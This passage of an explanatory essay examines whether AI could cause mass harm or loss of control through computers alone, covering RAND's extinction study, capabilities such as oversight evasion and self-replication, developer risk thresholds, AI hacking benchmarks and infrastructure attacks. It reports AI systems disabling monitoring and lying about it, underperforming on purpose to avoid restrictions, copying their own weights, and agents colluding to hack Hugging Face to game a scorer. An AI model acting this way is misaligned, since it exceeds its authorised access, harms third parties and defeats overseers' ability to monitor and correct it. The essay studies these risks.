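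Vermeer says none of the scenarios could happen by accident. That is convincing for the three he examined, in which somebody has to hunt down survivors or deceive inspectors for years. His claim does not cover extinction as a side effect, as in Vold and Harris's example of the solar panels and reactors, though causing extinction that way would take far more than digital skills.

Critics of the RAND study object that an advanced AI would have no reason to limit itself to three methods that humans had thought of. This is a strong objection to a forecast about superintelligence, because nobody can list what a vastly more intelligent opponent might invent. It matters less for the direct route, where the AI is roughly as capable as a very good programmer and hacker. Such an AI, or a person using it, would have to use existing weapons, factories and laboratories, and RAND examined the most obvious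 ones.

The critics' other objection is that RAND imagined an AI that has to kill people who are still free to fight back, rather than one that takes control first, as conquerors usually do. In May 1940 German bombers killed roughly a thousand people in Rotterdam, about one in nine thousand of the Dutch population, and the Netherlands surrendered almost at once. An AI might likewise need to kill few people, or none, to gain control of the rest. It could then bring about extinction by any means it liked, over centuries if necessary, because nobody could stop it.

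This makes three of RAND's requirements easier to meet. An AI in control would already command the physical systems and would have less need to hide. It could also tell people to build machines to replace them, so it would not have to survive without human maintainers until those machines were ready. The aim of extinction would still be as hard to explain, and perhaps harder, since people who obey would not be in the AI's way. They might still die if the AI wanted their land or energy for something else.

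But the Dutch surrendered to an army already in their country. An AI that could act only through computers would need a substitute, such as soldiers who followed its orders or an unbreakable hold on electricity and water. Armies from outside also ended the occupation of the Netherlands after five years. A patient AI would have to keep its hold everywhere for as long as its plan took. Under this reply, extinction therefore depends on lasting loss of control, and RAND's study did not set out to measure how difficult that is.

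### What taking control would require

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) lists seven capabilities relevant to loss of control and says the list is incomplete.

- Agentic capabilities: making and carrying out plans, delegating tasks, using many tools and reaching goals in spite of obstacles.
- Deception: systematically giving others false beliefs, for example about the AI's own aims.
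- Theory of mind: working out what people believe, what moves them and how they reason.
- Situational awareness: using information about itself and its circumstances, such as the fact that it is facing a test.
- Oversight evasion: getting round monitoring or disabling it.
- Persuasion: convincing people to believe or do something.
- Autonomous replication and adaptation: making or maintaining copies and variants of itself.

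None of these is a physical ability, which sets them apart from RAND's requirements. An AI could use all seven through a screen and a network connection. They are still broad, since theory of mind and persuasion are social skills, and reaching goals in spite of obstacles is close to what sceptics mean by general agency. A takeover might therefore require much more than good programming, even if it required no robots.

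Capabilities are also only one of three conditions in the report. The AI must have a propensity to use them against human control, and people must have deployed it where it has the opportunity to do so. That opportunity depends on how critical the surrounding systems are, what the AI can reach from them, and what it is permitted to do. For example, an agent that manages cloud servers can create new computing resources for itself, but a customer-service chatbot cannot.

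The evidence for these capabilities comes mostly from laboratory experiments. When researchers gave models a goal and told them to achieve it at all costs, some disabled a simulated monitoring system and then made false statements about what they had done. Models can sometimes detect that they are being tested, and in some experiments they scored lower than usual after being told that a high score would lead to restrictions. In one study, a model copied what it had been told were its own code and weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) to a new server. However, models could not reliably pass the identity checks that cloud companies require of new customers.

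Bengio and colleagues concluded that long-term autonomous operation was not yet feasible, because agents lost track of longer tasks and often could not adapt to unexpected obstacles. This is now the most outdated part of their assessment. It rests on tests from 2025 or earlier, and they reported that the length of task agents can handle had doubled about every seven months since 2019. METR has since estimated 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, but long software tasks are not the same as months of hidden work while people are looking for it.

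In September, Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) still reported that AI would have to get much better at long-term planning, hiding its actions, evading oversight, gaining access to real-world systems and resisting shutdown. It also cited recent cases of agents acting autonomously and maliciously. These cases show that agents may try some of these things outside a laboratory, but not that an agent could keep going after its developers noticed.

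The seven capabilities concern an AI that actively works against its overseers. Bengio and colleagues set aside what they call passive loss of control, in which people gradually hand over more decisions to AI. Digital autonomy might well be enough for that, since many important decisions consist of reading and writing documents.

### No agreed list, no agreed threshold

The *Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025), written for the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, found that experts disagree about which capabilities and propensities an AI would need to cause loss of control. They also disagree about what each capability consists of. For example, some researchers think an AI must be able to copy itself to spread and adapt, while others do not think this is strictly necessary. There is no accepted level at which any capability becomes dangerous, and no method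 for judging several moderate capabilities that an AI uses together.

Stix and colleagues note that experts appeared to regard the AI of 2025 as not capable enough for loss of control. But without a threshold, nobody can say how far short it fell or whether a given improvement has closed the gap. Neither a sceptic who names a missing ability nor someone who claims that AI is nearly there can point to an accepted standard.

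The literature also contains fewer concrete scenarios than its size suggests. Stix and colleagues reviewed 130 works and found 40 scenarios that met at least one of four definitions of loss of control. Only 12 of the 40 described the outcome concretely enough to estimate its cost. Two of these involved the disruption of critical infrastructure, two an engineered pandemic, and four human extinction. The other four involved war, a cyber incident, economic disruption and the manipulation of people. Chin similarly complains that accounts of extinction from AI rarely include the steps by which today's systems would lead to it.

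The costs of the 12 scenarios ranged from about $30 billion to $550 trillion. Stix and colleagues call the eight that stop short of extinction "bounded", meaning that people could contain the damage, though perhaps with great losses. In one, an AI locks administrators out of critical systems, and hospitals and ports slow almost to a stop. People eventually take the systems offline and recover slowly. The AI acts entirely through computers, and it causes mass harm and a temporary loss of control.

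The term "strict" is reserved for permanent disasters that affect all of humanity, such as extinction. A world in which people survive but live permanently under machines they cannot overrule is hard to classify under this scheme, and the playbook leaves out gradual disempowerment because it is too uncertain. Financial cost is also a poor measure of disempowerment, since an economy run by AI might be rich.

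Because the thresholds are unsettled, Stix and colleagues advise governments and companies to consider carefully where they deploy AI, which tools and connections they give it, and what they authorise it to do. This is sensible advice for the direct route, where an AI's reach depends on connections that people have made. Stix and colleagues expect the advice to become harder to follow as AI improves, because these restrictions make an AI less useful and companies will want to loosen them.

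### Where developers draw their lines

AI companies have had to choose thresholds without waiting for agreement. According to Chin, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, recognises three shared areas of concern: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; advanced cyber threats; and advanced autonomous behaviour. Treating them separately makes sense because a model can be dangerous in one area and harmless in another, and because the remedies differ. Refusing questions about pathogens, for example, does not stop an agent from tampering with its own monitoring.

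The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect on 8 July has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model crosses the lower one if it can significantly help people with basic technical training, such as a science degree, to obtain and use a known type of weapon with catastrophic potential. The higher one concerns new weapons whose effects could match or exceed those of COVID-19. A model crosses it if a well-funded team could use the model instead of having to recruit one of the world's few hundred or so specialists.

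Both thresholds measure what people could do with the AI's help, and neither requires the AI to plan, act by itself or want anything. They also assume that the people can do the laboratory work. Only trials can show how much AI helps beginners with that work.

A separate threshold for research applies in principle to any field where rapid progress could threaten international security, including energy, robotics and weapons. For now Anthropic tests only for the automation of AI research. Under Anthropic's policy, a model crosses the threshold if it could replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if two years' worth of AI progress happens in one year for reasons that probably include automation. If the effective scale of AI normally grows 9-fold in a year, it would have to grow about 81-fold. Doubling researchers' productivity would not necessarily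 be enough, because research also depends on other things.

In 2025 the company's first threshold for AI research had been much lower. Stix and colleagues record that a model had to be able to do all the work of an entry-level remote researcher. Google DeepMind's first threshold at the time was instead a substantial acceleration of AI development compared with the past. Neither company framed its threshold in terms of loss of control.

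The consequences of crossing a line have also changed. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Anthropic committed in the first version of its policy to pausing development if it could not put adequate protections in place before a model reached the next level. Since February 2026, the policy has separated what Anthropic plans to do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry, and the company says it cannot commit to the recommendations unilaterally.

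Anthropic singles out AI research partly because it probably suits the current strengths of AI and is easier to assess than other fields. Its policy also gives the reason behind the indirect route, which is that automated research could by itself speed up progress so much that all the other threats developed very quickly. A leading developer therefore takes this argument seriously enough to plan around it, though that does not prove the argument. The threshold is hard to reach with programming skill alone, because a model that replaced an entire research staff would have to decide what is worth investigating, and sceptics think agents are weakest at that.

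Another of Anthropic's thresholds is closer to a catastrophe that an AI could start entirely through computers. It applies to AI systems that people rely on heavily and that have extensive access to sensitive assets and a moderate capacity for independent action and subterfuge. The danger is irreversible sabotage that makes a later global catastrophe much more likely. Anthropic expects this to matter first inside AI companies, where a system might interfere with the training of its successors or with the evidence about whether they are safe. The system would not have to escape, because the company would already have given it the access it needed. The sabotage would not harm anyone by itself, and if people caught it in time, they could discard the successor and train another.

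## How much harm could autonomous cyber operations do?

Cyber operations are the strongest case for the direct route because an AI that can hack can get access that nobody gave it, unlike an AI that sabotages its own developer using access the developer gave it.

Hacking suits agents unusually well. All the work happens on computers, and success is usually clear at once, as when a locked file opens. A failed attempt does the attacker little harm, and an attacker can often practice unseen on a copy of the target's software. Developers can also train agents to hack by reinforcement learning, because a program can check the results. Mistakes are riskier on a live network, where they may set off an alarm, but an attacker who tries many targets needs to succeed only once.

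### Finding flaws and using them

In April 2026 Anthropic (2026) announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that it said could surpass all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting flaws in software. Instead of releasing it, the company set up Project Glasswing, which let about 50 organisations, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, use the model to repair important software before attackers had anything similar.

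Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that the project's partners found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity within a month. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser, more than ten times as many as it had found two versions earlier with an older Claude model.

Anthropic also ran Mythos on more than 1,000 open-source projects. The model reported 6,202 flaws that it rated high or critical. Reviewers, mostly at independent security firms, checked 1,752 of these and found that 90.6% were real but only 62.4% were high or critical. One of the real flaws was in wolfSSL, an encryption library that runs on billions of devices. Before the developers fixed the flaw, an attacker could have used it to set up a fake bank website that looked genuine.

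A flaw can let an attacker into a company's network, but to take over the network, the attacker has to move from one machine to the next, often through dozens of steps. The UK government's AI Security Institute tests whether AI models can do this on simulated networks called cyber ranges. One range, "The Last Ones", has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. The institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that Mythos was the first model to complete it, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. Its *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a later version succeeded in 6 of 10. The later version also completed 3 of 10 attempts at a range built around operational technology, the computers that run industrial equipment.

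These networks were easy targets because the agents started with a foothold inside, nobody was defending the networks, and there was no penalty for setting off an alarm. The institute concluded that Mythos could attack small, weakly defended companies once it had access, but said it could not tell how the model would do against good defences.

It then built harder ranges. The hardest, Zero Energy, has stronger security controls and no planted route for the attacker to find. In December, the AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported that both OpenAI models solved it in every run they completed, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never had. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded 12 times out of 12. Its quickest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50 in computing, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026).

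Thesis9 also cautions that the institute had switched off the model's safeguards, that a set-up error gave it a head start, and that there was still no security team watching. The result is therefore good evidence of the model's skill, but it doesn't show much about what a customer could do with the public version. Even so, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre told organisations to reassess their resilience immediately, as Constantin reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026). Only eight months earlier, the best model had failed most of its attempts on a much weaker network.

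### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, without being asked, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. OpenAI was testing several models on ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks in which an agent must exploit a given flaw in a program and retrieve a string of characters, called a flag, as proof. The agents were supposed to work separately and without internet access.

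Two METR researchers and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI investigating the incident. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents found a way to communicate on an unauthorised message board. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in five days, and about 700 of them later attacked Hugging Face. Most were copies of an unreleased model. Greenblatt's summary of the investigation (2026) attributes roughly 5% of the activity to GPT-5.6 Sol.

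The agents seemed to want a passing score. Many had impossible tasks because the flaw they were given could not be exploited. Within hours they worked out how to produce the flags without doing the tasks, but they believed that an automatic scorer would also check how they had obtained the flags. They hoped to find clues at Hugging Face about how the scorer worked, and METR judged that this mattered more to them than stealing answers. Their written reasoning shows that they knew the attack went beyond their task. More than 90% of the 533 agents already active on the board joined in anyway, largely because they expected the attack to help the group. OpenAI's version of the scorer did not make the check they feared, so the attack gained them nothing.

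The agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers, took full control of at least one and downloaded four private code repositories, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). Hugging Face told The Record that it had found no sign of tampering with its public models and datasets. The agents also broke into OpenAI's own systems and read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for a tool the company used to monitor its network.

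OpenAI was slow to understand what was happening. One of its teams saw an agent using a message board in late May, and a monitoring tool flagged suspicious activity on 27 June, but the staff on call let the test continue. Hugging Face cut the agents off on 13 July and announced the break-in three days later. OpenAI did not connect the break-in to its own agents until 20 July, according to its *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). The company called the incident a "warning shot".

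This incident is better evidence for the direct route than any test, because the target was a working company with its own security staff and no human chose it. A person with the same access who wanted to do harm might have tampered with models that thousands of other companies download. Anthropic and Meta have said that their models also hacked real systems during testing.

But the agents had advantages that most attackers lack, including a leading laboratory's computing power and reduced safeguards. Many agents stopped when their runs ended, and METR does not know why so many runs ended at once. METR also did not examine whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. It had to rely on AI systems to read most of the material, and those systems often made mistakes.

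### The Binance theft

AI played a smaller role in the largest known theft of the year. On about 29 October, hackers took more than $6 billion from Binance, the world's largest cryptocurrency exchange. The FBI blamed North Korea, according to Radcliffe's *FBI Says North Korea Behind $6 Billion Binance Crypto Theft*. Binance said the hackers had used fake job interviews and one of its own internal AI tools, according to The Korea Herald's *Binance says fake job interviews, AI tool used in $6 bln theft* (2026). EconoTimes' *Binance Traces $6.34 Billion Theft to Months-Long Intrusion Campaign* (2026) reports that they also used a tampered download for developers, and that these methods helped them reach the devices of the engineers who looked after the exchange's wallets.

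It is unclear how much the AI tool contributed. Hackers can fake a job interview or tamper with a download without AI. In February 2025 the FBI blamed North Korea for stealing about $1.5 billion from another exchange, Bybit, so the same state could already carry out such thefts. Perhaps the AI tool made the difference between a $1 billion theft and a $6 billion one, but Binance has not shown that. The theft is weak evidence that AI makes attackers more dangerous, and better evidence that a company's own AI tools can give attackers a new way in.

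The incident also shows that a company can lose a large amount of money without lasting damage to anyone outside it. Binance said that by 31 October it had replenished 98% of the affected token assets.

### Weaknesses in cryptography

Cryptography protects almost everything on the internet, so a weakness in it can affect systems that otherwise have nothing in common. In July 2026, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* described two new attacks that researchers had found using Mythos. One significantly weakened HAWK, a proposed digital signature method designed to withstand quantum computers. The other worked against a reduced version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its kind, that scrambles data in fewer rounds than the version people use. These first findings had no immediate practical effect.

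On 2 December the US National Security Agency said that AI companies had told it of discoveries affecting the security of some current cryptographic systems, according to PBS News' *Tech companies back U.S. call to upgrade encryption systems* (2026). *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) reports that conflicting warnings unsettled the markets that week. On 5 December Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI said in a joint statement that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses were in the underlying mathematics, so they had been there from the start.

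The companies said there was no immediate threat to the public and that the official American standards for post-quantum cryptography, which resists quantum computers, were unaffected. They were keeping their methods secret and would move their own systems to the new standards by mid-2027, several years earlier than planned. They did not say which systems are weak or how much computing an attack would take, so outsiders cannot judge how close this is to the codebreaker that can decrypt any message within an hour.

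If an attack became practical, repairing the damage would be harder than fixing an ordinary flaw. Many organisations would have to replace the same component at once, including in equipment that nobody has updated for years. New cryptography also would not protect messages that somebody had already recorded.

In July the cryptographer Matthew Green, whom Willison (2026) quotes, took a more hopeful view. He said there could be no better time for AI to become good at codebreaking, because the world was already moving to new methods and AI could expose the weak ones before everyone depended on them. December's findings have not undermined that argument so far, since the new standards remain unbroken. But it holds only if organisations finish the move before someone less scrupulous makes the same discovery.

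### From digital to physical damage

None of these events killed anyone. Digital damage becomes physical when a machine stops or malfunctions and people cannot take over in time. Electricity matters most because water pumps, hospitals and payment systems all need it. The table shows the effects of some well-known attacks on essential services.

| Attack | What stopped | Time to recover | Known deaths |
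|---|---|---|---|
| Ukrainian power companies, 2015 | Electricity for about 225,000 customers | Up to 6 hours | None |
| WannaCry, 2017 | Computers at about a third of England's hospital trusts; about 19,000 appointments lost | About a week | None; researchers later found no rise in hospital deaths |
| NotPetya, 2017 | Shipping, factories and Ukrainian offices; losses of about $10 billion | Ten days to several months | None |
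| Colonial Pipeline, 2021 | A pipeline that carries nearly half the fuel for the US East Coast | 5 days to restart | None |
| Heating company in Lviv, 2024 | Heat for more than 600 blocks of flats in freezing weather | About 2 days | None |
| Change Healthcare, 2024 | Payments and insurance claims across US health care | Weeks to months | None confirmed |
| Synnovis, 2024 | Blood tests for several London hospitals; more than 10,000 appointments lost | Months | One, to which the attack contributed |

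Electricity, heat and fuel came back within days, but hospitals and payment systems took far longer because people had to rebuild the computers. The clearest evidence of deaths from cyberattacks also comes from hospitals. Researchers at the University of Minnesota estimated that ransomware, which locks data until the owner pays, killed between 42 and 67 older or disabled patients in American hospitals from 2016 to 2021. That toll is serious, but it is tens of thousands of times smaller than the several million deaths that Chin counts as catastrophic.

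Attacks on water systems have done less harm. The most famous case was in Oldsmar, Florida, in 2021, when somebody raised the setting for a caustic chemical to about a hundred times its normal level, and an operator watching the screen put it back at once. It may not have been an attack, since investigators never confirmed that an outsider had done it.

A longer power cut could do much more harm. During a winter storm in February 2021, more than 4.5 million homes and businesses in Texas lost electricity, some of them for days, and the state later counted 246 deaths from the storm, mostly from cold. A cyberattack that cut power for as long in the same weather might kill as many. In 2015 the insurance market Lloyd's and the University of Cambridge modelled a larger blackout, caused by malware that damages 50 generators in the north-eastern United States. In their scenario, about 93 million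 people lose power, some of them for weeks, and the cost ranges from $243 billion to more than $1 trillion. The researchers considered this improbable but technically possible.

A blackout could kill millions only if it covered a large region until water, food and medicine ran out, and help from outside also failed. No cyberattack has come close to causing such a blackout.

### Is there a ceiling?

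Sceptics can point to several limits on the damage. One is that defenders use the same models as attackers and can run them on their own code before anyone else sees it. Mozilla's 271 repairs are a good example. The AI Security Institute used AI models to search its own research platform for two weeks and found a mistake that would have let attackers impersonate other users. This advantage may well be decisive in the long run, because any one program has a limited number of flaws.

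But defenders still have to repair the flaws they find, and that takes time. By 22 May Anthropic had reported 530 serious flaws to the people who maintain open-source software, and they had fixed 75. It was early, and Anthropic expected many more repairs soon, but some maintainers had asked it to slow down because they could not keep up. Every user then has to install the repair, and a power company cannot restart a turbine's controls whenever it likes. AI models' safety filters may also block defensive work, as they did for some of the work when Hugging Face's security team tried to use leading models to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events from the July attack.

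The amount of harm depends heavily on how long attackers have to wait for models as good as the defenders'. Anthropic extended Glasswing to about 150 more organisations in June (*Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026), but that head start is temporary. Anyone can download an open-weight model and remove its safeguards. In 2025 such models were 6 to 10 months behind the best ones on cyber tasks. The AI Security Institute has since found a smaller gap, though it warns that open-weight models may not match the most recent jumps so quickly. If they do, an open-weight equivalent of April's Mythos will exist by early 2027.

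In August, more than 100 companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, warned that organisations had only months to prepare, and named hospitals and water treatment plants among the likely targets, according to Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026). Many of these companies sell AI or security products, so they have a commercial interest in the warning. Their letter also said that AI already gives defenders new ways to fix weaknesses that have built up for years, according to Insurance Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic Urge Cyber Defense Action as AI Models Improve* (2026). The most likely outcome seems to be a few dangerous years, followed by better security for the organisations that kept up. Small hospitals and town waterworks, which have hardly any security staff, are the least likely to keep up.

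Variety is another protection. Power companies use different equipment in different arrangements, so an attack designed for one may fail at the next. Until now this has made large attacks expensive, because experts had to study each target separately. AI weakens this protection more than any other. Even at ten times the cost of GPT-6.2 Astra's quickest run on Zero Energy, one attempt on each of a thousand networks would cost about half a million dollars. Different organisations also share more software than it appears. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers in a day, at organisations as different as airlines, banks and hospitals.

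Operators can also fall back on manual control. In Ukraine in 2015, technicians drove to the substations and switched the power back on by hand. This works where the equipment is intact and enough people know how to run it. It is harder if hundreds of sites fail at once or if a company has cut its staff because computers did the work, and impossible if the attack wrecks the machinery. Stuxnet destroyed about a thousand centrifuges, and a large power transformer can take more than a year to replace. But Stuxnet's makers had detailed knowledge of one plant and years to prepare, and no AI is publicly known to have done anything similar outside a simulation.

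The most persuasive argument that cyberattacks can do only limited harm is that none has ever caused mass death, although states have had skilled hackers for decades. This is partly because few attackers have wanted to cause it. Criminals want money, and most governments fear retaliation. An AI, or a group that did want mass death, might not hold back in the same way.

Russia's war against Ukraine suggests that even a skilled and determined attacker finds it hard to do lasting physical damage through computers. Russia had capable hackers, had attacked Ukraine's power grid before, and clearly wanted to shut it down, but its cyberattacks caused outages that lasted only hours. When it wanted to cut off Ukrainians' power all winter, it used missiles and drones. AI could change this by making skilled attacks cheap enough to launch by the thousand. So far there is evidence that AI makes such attacks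 cheaper, but not that this would lead to lasting physical damage.

### Which outcomes are within reach?

Cyber ability alone can already cause mass harm, if that includes very large financial losses. NotPetya cost about $10 billion without AI, and an attacker who could do the same to many companies at once might plausibly cause losses in the hundreds of billions. Hundreds or thousands of deaths seem possible if an attack damaged equipment at many power companies during extreme weather. Millions of deaths would require a failure to recover on a scale that no country has experienced in modern times. The main exception is an attack that helped to start a nuclear war.

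Hacking alone would not cause a lasting loss of control. The July agents gained administrator access to part of their own developer's systems and could read credentials for its monitoring tool, which is an alarming start. But once people understood what was happening, OpenAI stopped the tests and locked away the main model's weights. To keep control, an AI would have to maintain its access while people rebuilt or unplugged the machines it was using. It would also need power and hardware, which a successful attack on infrastructure might destroy.

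A cyberattack on its own could not cause extinction. It harms people by cutting off services they depend on, and many people, such as subsistence farmers and remote islanders, depend very little on those services. Even in rich countries, a few people would manage without them, as everyone did two centuries ago.

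## How much economic and strategic activity can be done through a computer?

People use computers to run companies, ministries and armies, and an AI that could do this work would gain influence without hacking anything. The extent of that influence would depend on how much of the work is done on a computer and how much of that computer work AI can do.

### Work that people can do from home

The best-known estimate dates from the first weeks of the COVID-19 pandemic. *How Many Jobs Can be Done at Home?* (Dingel and Neiman, 2020) calculated that 37% of US jobs could be done entirely from home. These jobs pay more than average and account for 46% of all US wages.

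The two economists used O*NET, a database in which the US Department of Labor describes nearly a thousand occupations, partly from surveys of workers. They ruled out an occupation if, for example, most people in it worked outdoors every day, or if operating vehicles or machinery was very important. They counted every other occupation as possible from home. This makes the figure an upper bound, because many things make working from home difficult without making it impossible. For instance, the method counts 98% of America's 8.8 million teachers as able to work from home. Without them, the figure falls by about six percentage points. When the economists judged each occupation themselves, they arrived at 32% of jobs and 42% of wages.

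The share of jobs that can be done from home varies by industry and country. It is 76% in finance and insurance but 4% in hotels and restaurants, and it exceeds 40% in Sweden and the United Kingdom but is below 25% in Mexico and Turkey. The figures for poor countries are probably too high, because Dingel and Neiman assume that an occupation involves the same tasks there as in the United States. Their method gives 21% for Laos, while another economist found about 9% using a survey designed for developing countries.

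AI usually takes over tasks rather than whole jobs, so Epoch AI later had a language model classify the tasks in O*NET instead of the occupations. It classified about 34% of tasks as remote, but only 13% of occupations had remote tasks as all five of their most important ones. Most jobs with some digital work also include work that somebody has to do in person. A nurse, for example, writes up notes but also changes dressings.

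Neither estimate was meant to measure what AI can do. A lawyer who works from home still has a licence, clients who trust her and a signature that courts will accept, while an AI with the same legal knowledge has none of these unless people give them to it.

### What AI does well on a screen

On some tests of office work, AI already does about as well as professionals. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) describes an OpenAI benchmark of 1,320 tasks from 44 mostly digital occupations, whose workers together earn about $3 trillion a year in the United States. The tasks take an expert seven hours on average. Other experts compare the AI's work with a professional's without knowing which is which, and in 2025 they judged the best model's work to be at least as good in 47.6% of cases. OpenAI has since reported 84.9% for GPT-5.5.

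OpenAI gave no GDPval score when it launched the stronger GPT-6 Astra in September, as TechRepublic's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Astra as Brockman Says the ‘AGI Era’ Has Arrived* (2026) points out. Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA v2.1 Benchmark* has newer results for the same tasks, with Claude Opus 5.5 in first place. But it compares models only with one another, so it does not show how far they have overtaken people.

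AI does much worse on the Remote Labor Index, which Mazeika et al. (2025) built from real freelance projects. The 240 projects come from Upwork, a website where clients hire freelancers, and half of them took the freelancer more than 11.5 hours (Scale Labs, *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*). Evaluators decide whether a reasonable client would accept the AI's work as at least equal to the freelancer's. At first, the best agent passed on 2.5% of projects. By July 2026, the figure was 15.8% (Center for AI Safety, *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*). Claude Opus 5.5 now leads Scale Labs' leaderboard with 21.25%, just ahead of GPT-6 Astra. The older Claude Opus 5 scores 99.4% on a software engineering test on the same page.

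Much of the difference comes from the kind of work. Freelancers on Upwork design rings, animate advertisements and draw floor plans, which requires a good eye and skill with graphical software. When a client wanted a bathroom redesigned, GPT-5.5 supplied an attractive picture made with an image generator, but its 3D model was crude and had no surface textures. The Center for AI Safety found that agents did no worse on projects that had taken people longer, and it concluded that time horizons, which work well for programming, describe this broader range of work poorly.

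Even a perfect score on both tests would not mean that AI could do the jobs. *GDPval* gives the AI a precise request and all the background it needs, and the tasks involve no communication with other people. The Remote Labor Index leaves out projects that require direct contact with clients, such as tutoring. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, therefore expect AI that scores highly to change office jobs the way coding agents have changed programming, with people spending more time planning, delegating and checking.

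Other tests give results in between. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scores 41.4% on AutomationBench, in which agents carry out workflows in business software, while its predecessor scored 18.1%. The model also scores 72.6%, with credit for partly finished tasks, on OSWorld 2.0, which tests whether an agent can operate a desktop computer.

The broadest evidence is in *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, for which Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) asked experienced workers to rate AI's answers to more than 6,000 kinds of text-based task. On tasks that take a person about an hour and a half, the share of leading models' answers that were usable without editing rose from 60% in mid-2024 to 70% in the third quarter of 2025. If that pace continues, the share will reach 88% to 97% by 2030 for most of the tasks, though the researchers call this an upper bound.

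Across all the models tested, the success rate was highest in installation, maintenance and repair, at 69%. Yet Dingel and Neiman found that people could do only about 1% of the jobs in that group from home. An AI may do well on the written tasks in these jobs, such as reporting on a broken boiler, but a person still has to do the repairs.

### Amdahl's law

The boiler illustrates why a large digital share need not bring large gains in output. Amdahl's law, which the computer scientist Gene Amdahl proposed in 1967 and sceptics now apply to AI research, gives the size of the gain. Suppose that a share *p* of the time a process takes becomes *s* times faster and the rest stays as it was. Then

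speed-up = 1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*)

Suppose a company needs 100 days to bring out a new product, 50 for design on computers and 50 for factory work. If AI makes the design a hundred times faster, it takes half a day, and the product is ready after 50.5 days. With *p* = 0.5 and *s* = 100, the formula gives a speed-up of 1 / (0.5 + 0.005), or about 2. If design had taken 90 of the 100 days, the speed-up would be 1 / (0.1 + 0.009), or about 9.

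Making the AI even faster would hardly help. With infinitely fast design, the two results would rise only to 2 and 10. By then, the result depends on the size of the remaining part, which includes things people don't usually think of as work, such as waiting a week for an official's signature.

Amdahl's law applies to a process with fixed steps, but an economy can change its steps. During the pandemic, for example, many doctors saw patients by video instead of in a clinic. If cheap digital work can often replace physical work in this way, the gains could be far larger than the law implies.

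### Would the economy double or grow tenfold?

The elasticity of substitution measures how easily one input can replace another. When it is below 1, an activity that becomes much cheaper shrinks as a share of the economy. Epoch AI gives the example of farming, which feeds more people than ever but makes up only 1% or 2% of American output. When the elasticity is above 1, the activity grows in importance, as textiles did in Britain during the Industrial Revolution.

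Epoch assumes that AI can do all remote work, that the amount of such work grows by a factor of 100 to 1,000, and that half of the people displaced move into non-remote work. The effect on American output depends on the elasticity of substitution between remote and non-remote work. With an elasticity of 0.5, which Epoch treats as a pessimistic lower bound, output roughly doubles. With an elasticity of 10, which Epoch considers more likely, it grows more than tenfold. Over ten years, a doubling would mean annual growth of about 7%, and a tenfold increase more than 25%.

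The pessimistic case is Amdahl's law in another form. If *R* and *N* are the amounts of remote and other work compared with today, Epoch's equation for output at an elasticity of 0.5 becomes

output = 1 / (0.34/*R* + 0.66/*N*)

If *R* rises to 100 and *N* stays at 1, output is 1.5 times today's, and adding more digital workers can't raise it much further. Output reaches about 1.9 times today's when displaced office workers take physical jobs, which raises *N* by about a quarter. Whether the economy doubles or grows tenfold therefore depends almost entirely on the elasticity.

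Epoch's main evidence for a high elasticity comes from the pandemic. About a third of American workers began working from home, yet output fell by only about 9%, less than many economists had predicted. A model fitted to these data gave an elasticity of 12.9, though Epoch warns against taking the exact number seriously.

The pandemic evidence is weaker than it looks, because nurses, farmers and lorry drivers kept going to work throughout. The figures show that office workers could do much the same tasks elsewhere, but they show little about whether a hundred times as much office work could make up for a shortage of nurses. Epoch considers a related objection, that the damage was small because people could already do so many tasks remotely, and replies that AI would then have more to automate. That is true, but in-person work would still limit output. If half of all work could be done remotely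 and the elasticity of substitution between remote and in-person work were 0.5, output could at most double unless people changed jobs.

Epoch also uses studies of how easily skilled workers can replace unskilled ones, which suggest an elasticity of perhaps 4. But skilled work is often physical. Dingel and Neiman found that only 5% of doctors, nurses and other health practitioners could do their jobs from home. They also warned that remote jobs and other jobs probably depend on each other in important ways, so the share of remote jobs alone isn't enough to calculate output.

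Forecasts for the AI of a few years ago were much lower. In *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI*, the economist Daron Acemoglu estimated that AI would raise productivity by no more than about 0.7% over ten years, but he assumed that companies would find it profitable to automate only about 5% of tasks in that time. Epoch considers what would happen if AI did every remote task, and an agent that fails almost four out of five freelance projects is still some way from that. If AI could do them all, a doubling would be a cautious estimate, but a tenfold increase depends on an elasticity that nobody has observed at anything like that scale. It is similarly uncertain whether extra digital researchers could make up for scarce computing power in AI research.

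### Strategic work

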